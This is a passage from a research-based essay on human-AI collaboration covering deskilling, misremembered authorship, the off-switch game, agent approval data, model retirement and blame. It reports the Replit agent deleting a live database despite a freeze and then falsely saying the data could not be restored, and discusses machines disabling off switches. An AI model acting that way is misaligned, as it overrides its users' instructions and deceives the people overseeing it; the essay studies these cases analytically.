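Sharma and colleagues call for interviews with users, analysis across many conversations and randomised trials. A workplace study could combine all three. It would randomly assign several hundred analysts to their usual assistant, a less sycophantic version of it or no AI, and follow them for at least six months. Each month the analysts would estimate how likely various claims about their markets were to be true, and the researchers would later check which were. The researchers would test everyone again a month after removing the assistants, to see whether any effect lasted.

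The study would have to distinguish distortion from learning, since both change people's minds. One suitable measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability a person gives to a claim, and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. An analyst who is 60% sure of many ideas, and right about 60% of them, scores 0.24. If an agreeable assistant raises her confidence in all of them to 98%, her score worsens to 0.38, although she hasn't changed her mind about a single one. If the assistant teaches her something about the market, her score improves.

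Such a trial would be too small to measure rare, severe harms. If none of 600 people developed a delusion, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n for n people), which would mean 5,000 cases among a million users. To measure harm that rare, researchers would need to follow a very large, unselected group of users across all their conversations, with their consent. Only the companies that run the assistants have records on that scale.

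## Whether the human keeps the skill to work and judge alone

After six weeks of working with an AI, an analyst could have accurate beliefs about heat pumps and still be worse at her job than when she began. If her next client forbids AI because the sales figures are confidential, she may find that she can no longer build a demand forecast by herself. She may also have become worse at spotting a bad forecast, whether a person or an AI wrote it. If the client asks who thought of dividing the market by building age, she may sincerely credit herself when the idea was the AI's.

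A person can therefore lose the skill to do the task, the ability to judge the AI's work, or the knowledge of which contributions were her own. One loss doesn't imply the others. A film critic can judge films without being able to direct one, and an analyst whose skills are intact can still misremember where an idea came from.

Ordinary automation can erode skill and judgement, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators, but it seldom confuses people about authorship, because output such as a spreadsheet total doesn't feel like a thought. An analyst can more easily mistake an AI assistant's suggestions for her own ideas, because they come in sentences much like hers and she then rewrites them. The nearest precedents involve other people's work. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which programmers often passed off copied code as their own and people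 who brainstormed together unknowingly claimed one another's ideas.

### Endoscopists with and without a polyp detector

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an expert's skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how well 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres detected adenomas without the software, before and after it came into routine use. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. After adjusting for other measured factors, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

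This study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never had the software, so the season, a general trend or a change in the patients could explain some or all of the decline.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

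| Endoscopists | Before the software | While using it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after using the software than before. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using the software with other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. If so, the analyst would be most at risk when she has to do one report alone during a year of assisted ones.

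But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also can't rule out a modest loss. Given the margin of error, these doctors' true detection rate after the software was removed could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%, and 23% would be nearly as large a fall as in Poland. Individual doctors also varied widely. Six got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

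### Programmers learning a new library

Unlike the endoscopists, who already had the skill they might lose, a beginner who works with AI may never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. The assistant could write the full solution if asked. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

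The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

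The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
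| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly check and repair the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The programmers who kept going back to the AI for repairs took the longest and learned the least, so frequent exchanges with an assistant evidently don't guarantee learning. The higher-scoring groups all asked for explanations. However, the groups were tiny, and because people chose their own methods, those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

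Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, though their trial didn't test this. Some people in the trial spent several minutes composing a single question, and the thinking this took may have taught them something. Someone who hands a whole task to an agent has less need to compose questions.

### What happens when the help stops

The quiz measured what programmers had learned about something new. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) examined skills that most adults already have, in three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants. They worked through fraction or reading problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant for the fraction problems already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three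 more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but someone bad at fractions could reach three by asking the AI. This removed 26% of the people working alone but only 3% of those with AI, so the AI group probably kept more weak participants. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

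Giving up explains only part of the remaining gap. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the others.

The people who did worst had used the AI mainly to get answers. They made up 61% of the AI group in the second experiment and solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The groups had scored about the same before they had the AI, but people chose how to use it, so the way they used it may not have caused the difference.

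Missed practice explains the pattern at least as well as lost skill does. People working alone did eleven fraction problems before the final three, while someone who asked for every answer did almost none. Liu and colleagues also think that fast answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone starts to feel like more effort than it used to, which might explain the skipping. But these participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, whereas an analyst who gives up on a forecast may lose the client. The AI sessions also lasted only minutes and the tests followed immediately, so the effect might have vanished by the next morning, or might build up over months of daily use.

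### Knowing when the work is wrong

Skill at a task and skill at checking it overlap. A programmer who can't say why a piece of code fails will have trouble supervising an AI that writes code. With this in mind, Shen and Tamkin tested finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, and left out writing code, which they expect to matter less. The lower scores are therefore some evidence of weaker judgement, but only indirect evidence, because the programmers weren't given faulty AI code to check.

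A person also needs to know when her own judgement is poor, so that she can ask someone else. Shaw and Nave's participants were more confident with an assistant, even though it was often wrong. But the programmers who had used AI reported learning less than the others did, and they were right. So an analyst may realise that she hasn't learned much about forecasting and still be too sure of the forecast in front of her.

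Liu and colleagues suggest that such misjudgement could develop over time because people learn what they are capable of by struggling with problems alone, and someone who always has help doesn't learn this. She could then overrate herself, or underrate herself and ask for help she doesn't need. Their experiments didn't measure this.

### Whose idea it was

Zindulka and colleagues tested whether people remember which work they did alone and which they did with AI. They asked 184 people to come up with five ideas, each a few words long, for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then to write a sentence about each idea. Participants had a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 mini for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so they had it for both steps, only one, or neither. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with unfamiliar ones. For each sentence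 they remembered working on, they said whether the idea and the wording had each come from them alone or with AI, and how sure they were.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source | Confidence about the idea (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80 |
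| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 79 |

When the AI had supplied the idea and the person had written it up, people identified the idea's source correctly less often than they would have by guessing. They mostly mistook the AI's ideas for their own. They were nearly as confident as when they had produced both the idea and the sentence, and their confidence was not a useful guide to which answers were right.

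Memory research offers an explanation for why people might mistake an AI's ideas for their own. People usually infer where an idea came from using other things they remember, such as the setting or the effort of thinking, rather than recalling a stored label. If two sources sound alike, these clues are weak, and people rely on how familiar or easy the idea seems. Someone who has spent time developing the AI's idea remembers working on it, and may take those memories as evidence that she invented it.

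The study's design may have made the confusion look worse. At the second session, people saw only the sentences, so someone who recognised her own writing might have assumed the idea was hers too. That assumption is wrong only when the idea and the sentence came from different sources, which roughly matches the pattern in the table. But the analyst is in the same position when she rereads her report, because the page doesn't show where each idea began. Her division of the market by building age was an AI's idea in her own words, the combination people remembered worst.

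Participants also overestimated how well they had done overall, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. A person who got 60% of the ideas right would typically have guessed about 67%. These estimates covered work done both with and without AI, so they don't show that AI made people more overconfident.

A saved conversation could settle most questions of authorship, and the participants had no access to theirs. But even with a saved conversation, the analyst has little reason to look up an idea she is sure was hers. Courts and journals sometimes ask authors to declare their use of AI months after the work, and a mistaken memory could make that declaration wrong. She may also check an idea less carefully if she thinks she reasoned her way to it. If she later presents the idea to the assistant as her own and the assistant agrees, she may count two opinions in its favour when both came from the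 same model.

Except for people who did everything themselves, those who left both the idea and the sentence to the AI remembered the idea's source best. A self-automator may therefore know quite well whose work she is submitting. But the evidence from the programmers suggests that she learns little from it, so her way of working may be among the worst for skill.

### What the consultants learned

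The results of the study of 244 consultants seem more encouraging about close collaboration. Its researchers wrote in Fortune (2026) that cyborgs gained a new skill in working with AI, which they call "newskilling", and kept their professional expertise by staying engaged. Centaurs deepened their expertise but learned little about AI, and self-automators gained neither kind of skill. MIT Sloan is less favourable about the cyborgs, saying that they "gained little in the way of domain expertise." The two accounts are compatible, since the cyborgs could have kept their expertise without adding much to it.

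However, the researchers seem to have inferred these changes without testing for them. They had the memos, the records of AI use and follow-up interviews. None of the published summaries, including the one from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, mentions a test of what the consultants could do alone before or after the task. The centaurs' accuracy may only reflect skill they already had. An interview can show that a consultant feels she has learned something, but it doesn't test whether she has. Writing a single memo also leaves little time to lose expertise, so the claim that cyborgs "kept" theirs would probably have been true of almost anyone.

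The programming trial, which did include a test, supports a weaker version of the claim about centaurs. Programmers who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors worked much as centaurs do. They scored 65%, about the same as people without AI, so they apparently learned as much as they would have alone but no more. Cyborgs are harder to place because they use the AI throughout, whether they ask it to explain its code or to repair the code again and again. In the trial, programmers who asked for explanations scored 86%, while those who asked for repeated repairs scored 24%. The kind of question a person asks may therefore predict what she will learn better than whether she is a cyborg or a centaur.

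### When a lost skill is harmless

Hardly anyone can still extract a square root by hand, and this rarely causes problems because calculators do it reliably. A defender of AI can similarly argue that if an assistant drafts reports or writes code well and is always available, an analyst can spend her time on something else, as people did when they stopped memorising telephone numbers.

The comparison holds for some skills. Liu and colleagues reply that a lost skill may be a step towards others, as fractions are towards algebra, so a pupil who never masters fractions loses more than fractions. Availability can also fail, as it did for the analyst whose new client forbids AI. But the comparison is weakest when she needs the lost skill to check the substitute. Suppose the assistant makes an error in a share e of its forecasts and she catches a share s of those errors. The share of forecasts that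 reach the client with an error is

e × (1 − s)

If the assistant is wrong in 5% of forecasts and the person checking them catches 80% of the errors, 1% of forecasts reach the client with an error. If a year of easy approval leaves her catching only 20%, the figure rises to 4%. But if the assistant's error rate also falls to 1% over that year, the figure is 0.8%, and the client is slightly better off despite her decline. A loss of checking skill is therefore harmless as long as the AI improves fast enough to make up for it.

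But somebody has to know that e has fallen, and finding out takes the same skill. A few specialists can test a calculator for everyone, because it gives every user the same answer to the same sum. They could also test an assistant, but its errors can depend on what the analyst hopes to hear, so their figure may not apply to her conversation. Schwartz could find the error in Claude's physics because he knew how to do the calculation himself. A student who had always left such calculations to Claude might not have known where to look.

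### Testing all three losses

To find out which skills people lose, researchers would have to test people before they start using an assistant. Neither the programming trial nor the consultant study did this for the skills in question. Researchers could then randomly assign people to work for six months with an ordinary assistant, with one that gives hints and explanations before answers, or with none. Including both beginners and experts would help distinguish skills that people lost from skills they never gained.

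At the end, everyone would do one task alone, look for planted errors in an AI's work on another, and say which ideas in their own earlier reports had come from the AI. The researchers could check those last answers against the saved conversations. The calculator comparison would largely hold if people got worse at the task but still caught the errors. If they caught fewer errors than before, it would hold only where the AI had become more reliable in the meantime. A second round of tests, two months after the assistants were removed, would show whether skills recover, as they may have in Norway.

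The effects could be small. Detecting one the size of the drop in Liu and colleagues' second experiment would take about 400 people per group, and the programming trial had 26 per group. Someone would also have to supervise the tests. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter instructions.

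## Whether the human can direct, stop and keep the same partner

An analyst who has kept all her skills can still lose control of the work if she can't use her judgement before an AI agent acts. Suppose she leaves an agent to tidy the heat-pump report overnight, and it emails the draft to the client without her approval. She would have known not to send it yet.

### When asking is worth the interruption

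If an agent asks about everything, the human might as well do the work herself. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a simple game that shows when a machine gains by asking. The machine aims to benefit a human but is uncertain what would benefit her. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. Acting at once in the game means getting round human oversight, for example by disabling an off switch, but in an office it may just mean carrying on with the job.

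Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the machine asks a human who knows the answer, the action goes ahead only when it is good:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

So asking gains 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for a human who always judges correctly. If U is the value of the action, the gain over the better of acting and doing nothing is the smaller of two quantities:

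- E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), the benefit that a machine which did nothing would miss
- E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0), the harm that a machine which acted at once would cause

Neither can be negative, so asking such a human never does worse than the alternatives.

Their game has no penalty for asking the human, but a real interruption takes time. If each question subtracts 1 unit from the result, a machine that correctly estimates the probability at 0.6 will still ask, and will average 5. A machine that wrongly estimates it at 0.95 calculates an average of 9 from acting and 9.5 from asking, before the deduction. Since the gain of 0.5 is less than the 1 unit subtracted, it acts, and averages only 2. It loses 3 units through overconfidence alone, even though it is trying to do what the human would want.

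| Machine's belief that the action is good | Expected value of acting | Expected value of asking (before its cost) | Gain from asking | Human error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |

The last column covers a human who sometimes misjudges. If she is equally likely to allow a bad action and to stop a good one, asking her helps only when her error rate is lower than the machine's estimate of its own. A machine that is 95% sure of its action and estimates her error rate at 10% would therefore not ask her. Sometimes that is the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch.

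A machine's doubt is therefore useful in moderation. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when humans judge imperfectly, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that too much uncertainty makes the machine useless because it keeps waiting for permission.

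Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. In their formula, she allows an action of value U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means worse judgement. With β at 5, she is wrong about 12% of the time when 10 units are at stake and 40% of the time when only 2 are. An agent should then save its questions for decisions that matter. This works only if she can tell which those are, and the 12% growth rate looked like a placeholder when she typed it.

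The wording of the question matters too. If the assistant had asked in week one whether to use 12%, the analyst would have said yes. Asking where the figure came from would have revealed that it was a guess.

Asking a question early is also more worthwhile than it looks when many later steps depend on the answer. Suppose ten later steps all depend on the same doubtful point, and the machine is 95% sure of it. Asking gains 0.5 on each step, or 5 in total, while the single interruption loses 1. This example is not a theory of six-week partnerships, because the original game has only one decision and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves repeated exchanges for later work.

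### Agents that exceed their instructions

Having an agent ask for permission doesn't help when it ignores an answer it already has. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. According to Fortune (2025), which relied largely on his social media posts, the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

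It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he found that the restore function worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked and had violated explicit instructions. The admission that it violated instructions matches the other evidence, but the claim that it panicked is a poor guide to the cause, because a language model generates such a confession from the conversation so far, and this one had just given Lemkin false information about his data.

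The off-switch calculation explains only some of this. Lemkin had already told the agent not to change anything, so it had nothing left to ask. But an instruction in a conversation only makes some actions less likely. Lemkin complained in a post that he could not enforce a freeze, and reported that the agent broke it again seconds later.

Masad's remedies included automatically separating the development database from the live one and building a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. Separating the databases protects the live data no matter how badly the model estimates what its user wants.

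OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a newer model, built for long tasks, also took actions its users hadn't authorised. The company paused internal use of the model and restored limited access after adding safeguards. Neither case shows how common such behaviour is in ordinary work, since one involved a single customer and the other a limited trial inside a company.

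Still, if the agent must never contact the analyst's client, she would do better to keep it out of her email account than to rely in week six on an instruction she gave it in week one.

For actions that nobody can undo, even a nearly certain agent should ask. Suppose a command saves 10 minutes 99 times in 100 and destroys 1,000 minutes of work the other time. Running it without asking is worth

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1 minutes

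on average. Asking someone who knows whether it is safe is worth 9.9 minutes, less the time the question takes.

### Approving less and interrupting more

People who use agents every day seem to move away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asked users to approve each action. Users could instead approve everything automatically. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did it in over 40%.

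The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, and half of the turns were shorter than about 45 seconds.

These two trends are compatible. Someone who approves every action can refuse at each step and seldom needs to interrupt, whereas someone who has switched approval off has to watch and step in. People can also approve actions without reading them. An analyst who confirms 200 file edits in an afternoon may have read less of the work than a colleague who lets the agent run and then reads the finished file.

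The Decoder described the rise in interruptions as small, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". How large the change looks depends on whether one counts turns or sessions. A typical Claude Code session has four turns. If each turn were equally likely to be interrupted, a 5% rate per turn would mean at least one interruption in about 19% of four-turn sessions, and a 9% rate would mean at least one in about 31%.

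Neither rate measures how many of Claude's mistakes people catch. Suppose Claude makes a serious mistake in 6% of a beginner's turns and in 20% of an expert's, because the expert gives it harder work. If every interruption stopped a mistake, the beginner would catch five out of six and the expert fewer than half, although the expert interrupts more. But many interruptions had other causes. Only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted Claude more from the start than people who gave up after twenty.

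Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is roughly how an AI should behave under the off-switch calculation, if harder tasks bring more uncertainty. But Anthropic warns that Claude may not be asking at the right moments. When Claude stopped itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), while 11% of cases were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

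Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it, which is the pattern of cyborg working.

Each instruction from an expert led the AI to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. A person who understands the problem can probably give an instruction that stays valid for longer, so a long unattended run may be a sign of good direction.

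The 70% figure is hard to interpret. If Claude proposes three plans and the user picks one, the decision may count as hers, although Claude chose the options. Counting decisions also gives the same weight to naming a file as to dropping the client's original question.

The approval figures predate a change to Claude Code's default settings. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace step-by-step approval by default on most plans, and reported that the check had caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's tests. Automatic approval is now weaker evidence of a user's trust, because she no longer has to choose it. The check may well stop a command that would wipe a database, but a chapter built on a guessed growth rate falls outside what it checks for.

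All these data come from one company's measurements of its own product, and the sessions were mostly programming. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people may be slower to stop approving each step, or may stop without gaining another way to supervise.

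### When the maker replaces the model

A person who can direct and stop an AI assistant may still be unable to keep it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the menu in ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had built working routines around GPT-4o and others because they missed its warmth. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work, and promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired GPT-4o.

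On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that it had used their feedback to improve the personality and creative abilities of newer models. That percentage understates the loss, since 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and users on the free plan hadn't been able to choose GPT-4o since August.

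People kept their saved conversations, but a different model would now continue them. Much of what they had learned about GPT-4o was also no longer useful, such as which instructions it followed, which tone it would adopt and where it tended to go wrong. For work, knowing where a model tends to go wrong may matter most.

Suppose the analyst's old assistant makes ten errors in a report, eight of them in unit conversions. She has learned to check conversions closely and catches 90% of errors there, but only 20% elsewhere. Her new assistant makes six errors, one in a conversion and five elsewhere.

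| | Errors made | Missed in conversions | Missed elsewhere | Errors that reach the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 10 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| New assistant | 6 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Although the new assistant is better, the client gets a worse report until she learns where to look for its errors. The numbers in this example are invented, and she would benefit at once if the new assistant's remaining errors were also mostly in conversions. She could learn this sooner by keeping twenty old questions whose answers she has since confirmed, and giving them to every new model before she relies on it.

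Companies sometimes change or abandon ordinary software too, but someone with an old spreadsheet program on her own computer can usually keep using it. GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's computers, so subscribers couldn't keep a copy. No list of changes could fully describe how its successor differed, because nobody has a complete description of how either model behaves. Losing GPT-4o was more like losing a colleague, though a colleague can explain unfinished work to a successor and may answer questions after leaving.

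A maker can have good reasons to retire a model that people want to keep. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, and most of the identified chatbots in the logs of delusional users were versions of GPT-4o. Some of the warmth that people missed may have come from the same tendencies. Users who were attached to the old model probably did lose something when it was retired, but their attachment is weak evidence that it served them well.

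The surest protection against losing a model is to use one whose parameters the maker has published, because nobody can withdraw a copy that the user runs herself. She would have to provide the hardware, and might have to do without the strongest models. A maker that keeps its parameters private could still keep the old model available for longer after releasing its replacement, so that a person partway through a six-week report could finish it with the model she started with.

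### Who answers for joint work

If the client loses money because of the 12%, people will probably blame the analyst, whose name is on the report. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains how such blame can be misplaced. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

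One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters, one of which clogged on the night of the accident.

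In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the aircraft's computers handed primary control to the pilots. They misunderstood what was happening, and the aircraft crashed less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Regulators had certified the autopilot as software, and by that standard it had worked. No certificate covered how the pilots and the automation worked together, so Elish argues that the crew was the only part of the system that could officially have malfunctioned.

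Elish doesn't claim this always happens. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered none. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. The Replit case is similar because the agent plainly broke an instruction, and the company's chief executive accepted that this should never have been possible. The market report is more like the Air France flight. The assistant wrote fluent, consistent chapters, as its maker intended, so the only apparent fault is in the analyst's judgement.

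A good reply is that an analyst with six weeks has far more time to check than a pilot with four minutes. She chose to use the assistant, could have opened the sales records at any time, and signed the report. If signing it didn't make her answerable, she would have less reason to check the next one. Elish herself accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because society can't hold machines accountable in the same way.

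Excusing the human too easily is also dangerous. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes "moral outsourcing" in military and public work, where people under stress leave ethical and legal responsibility to an AI that seems objective.

The reply shows that the analyst should answer for the report, but not that she should answer alone or that she is to blame for everything in it. She could have found out that the 12% had no source, but only the maker could have told her that an unannounced update had made the assistant less likely to object. If her manager gave her an afternoon to check ten reports, the manager is to blame for that even if she was also careless. Blame for a joint failure doesn't have to add up to 100%, so blaming the maker doesn't reduce her blame.

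Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Her cases show that an operator can receive too much of the blame, but a few famous accidents are not enough to estimate how often this happens. None of them involved a language model.

### Measuring the control that remains

How much control people have over an agent depends partly on what would have happened if they had wanted something else. An ordinary log doesn't show this, because it only records what they did, such as approving or interrupting an action. An employer could learn some of this by asking people to review actions the agent took without asking for approval.

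Suppose an agent plans 1,050 actions in a week. It asks the analyst about 50, and she refuses ten. On Friday she reviews a random 100 of the 1,000 it took without asking and finds four she would have refused. This suggests that about 40 unwanted actions probably went ahead, so the agent asked her about only ten of the roughly 50 she would have stopped, or 20%. With a sample this small, the number of unwanted actions that went ahead could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to about 100, so she would need to review more actions or repeat the review for several weeks. The method also works only if she can still recognise a bad action.

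Researchers could test whether an agent obeys stop orders and new restrictions in a copy of its work environment, where it can't do real damage. They would give these at random moments, some on the first day and some after weeks, and record everything the agent did afterwards. Even 300 trials without a violation would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%, which may be too high for an agent that can delete a client's records.

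To test direction, they could change the human's aim halfway through in one copy and leave it unchanged in another. If the analyst reminds the agent in week four that the client asked whether to enter the market, the rest of the report should return to that question. If the report kept explaining how to enter, her instructions would no longer be having much effect, even if 70% of the planning was logged as hers.

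Whenever AI developers release a new model, they could measure how much replacing the old one disrupts users' work. They would randomly move half of the users who agree to take part to the new model, let the others keep the old one for two months, and compare how many errors went uncaught in each group. Short notice before retiring the old model would be justified if the gap closed within a week, but if it lasted for most of the two months, 15 days' notice would be far too little for people in the middle of long projects.

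## Whether the pair outperforms its better member, and for how long

The analyst could keep full control of her assistant and still make its work worse. Researchers call it *augmentation* when a pair beats the human working alone, and *synergy* when it beats whichever of the two does better alone. An employer needs to know about augmentation when deciding whether to buy the assistant, and about synergy when deciding whether the analyst should still work with it.

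Suppose the AI answers 1,000 questions about the heat-pump market and gets 80% right, while the analyst would get 70% right alone. She reviews every answer and rejects 10% of the right ones (80) and 40% of the wrong ones (80). She works out those 160 questions herself and gets 70% right. This corrects 56 wrong answers but replaces 24 right ones with wrong ones, so the pair scores 83.2%, higher than either would alone.

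If she catches only 10% of the wrong answers, she repairs 14 and still spoils 24. The pair then scores 79%, which is better than her 70% but worse than the AI's 80%. Let q be the AI's accuracy, c the share of wrong answers she rejects, f the share of right answers she rejects, and r her accuracy after rejecting. The pair's advantage over the AI alone is

(1 − q) × c × r − q × f × (1 − r)

With these numbers, she has to catch about 17% of the AI's errors to break even. Shaw and Nave's unpaid participants did only slightly better than that, rejecting about 20% of the wrong answers they received.

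### What the averages hide

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of them used older prediction software, not chat assistants. To compare scores on different scales, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (pair's average − comparison's average) / standard deviation of the scores

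In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers from 420 of them.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

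On average, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than its better member would have done alone. The 2026 figure for synergy rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers never measured the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Humans checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong.

The synergy test is also slightly biased against the pair. Researchers estimate the human's and the AI's scores with some error, then compare the pair with the higher estimate, which is more likely to be an overestimate. If all three were equally good and each estimate came from 50 people, the pair would appear worse by about 0.08 on average. The bias is smaller when one member is clearly better, and it's too small to explain either result in the table.

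The averages combine different kinds of task. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did worse than their better member on decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended, the estimate was +0.19. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two results probably isn't. Writing a market report involves both kinds of task, since the analyst drafts forty pages and chooses a growth rate.

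Which member was stronger mattered even more. Pairs did better than their stronger member when that was the human (+0.46) and worse when it was the AI (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks on which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

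Practice may help people learn when to do that. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included a condition in which people learned whether their answers were right.

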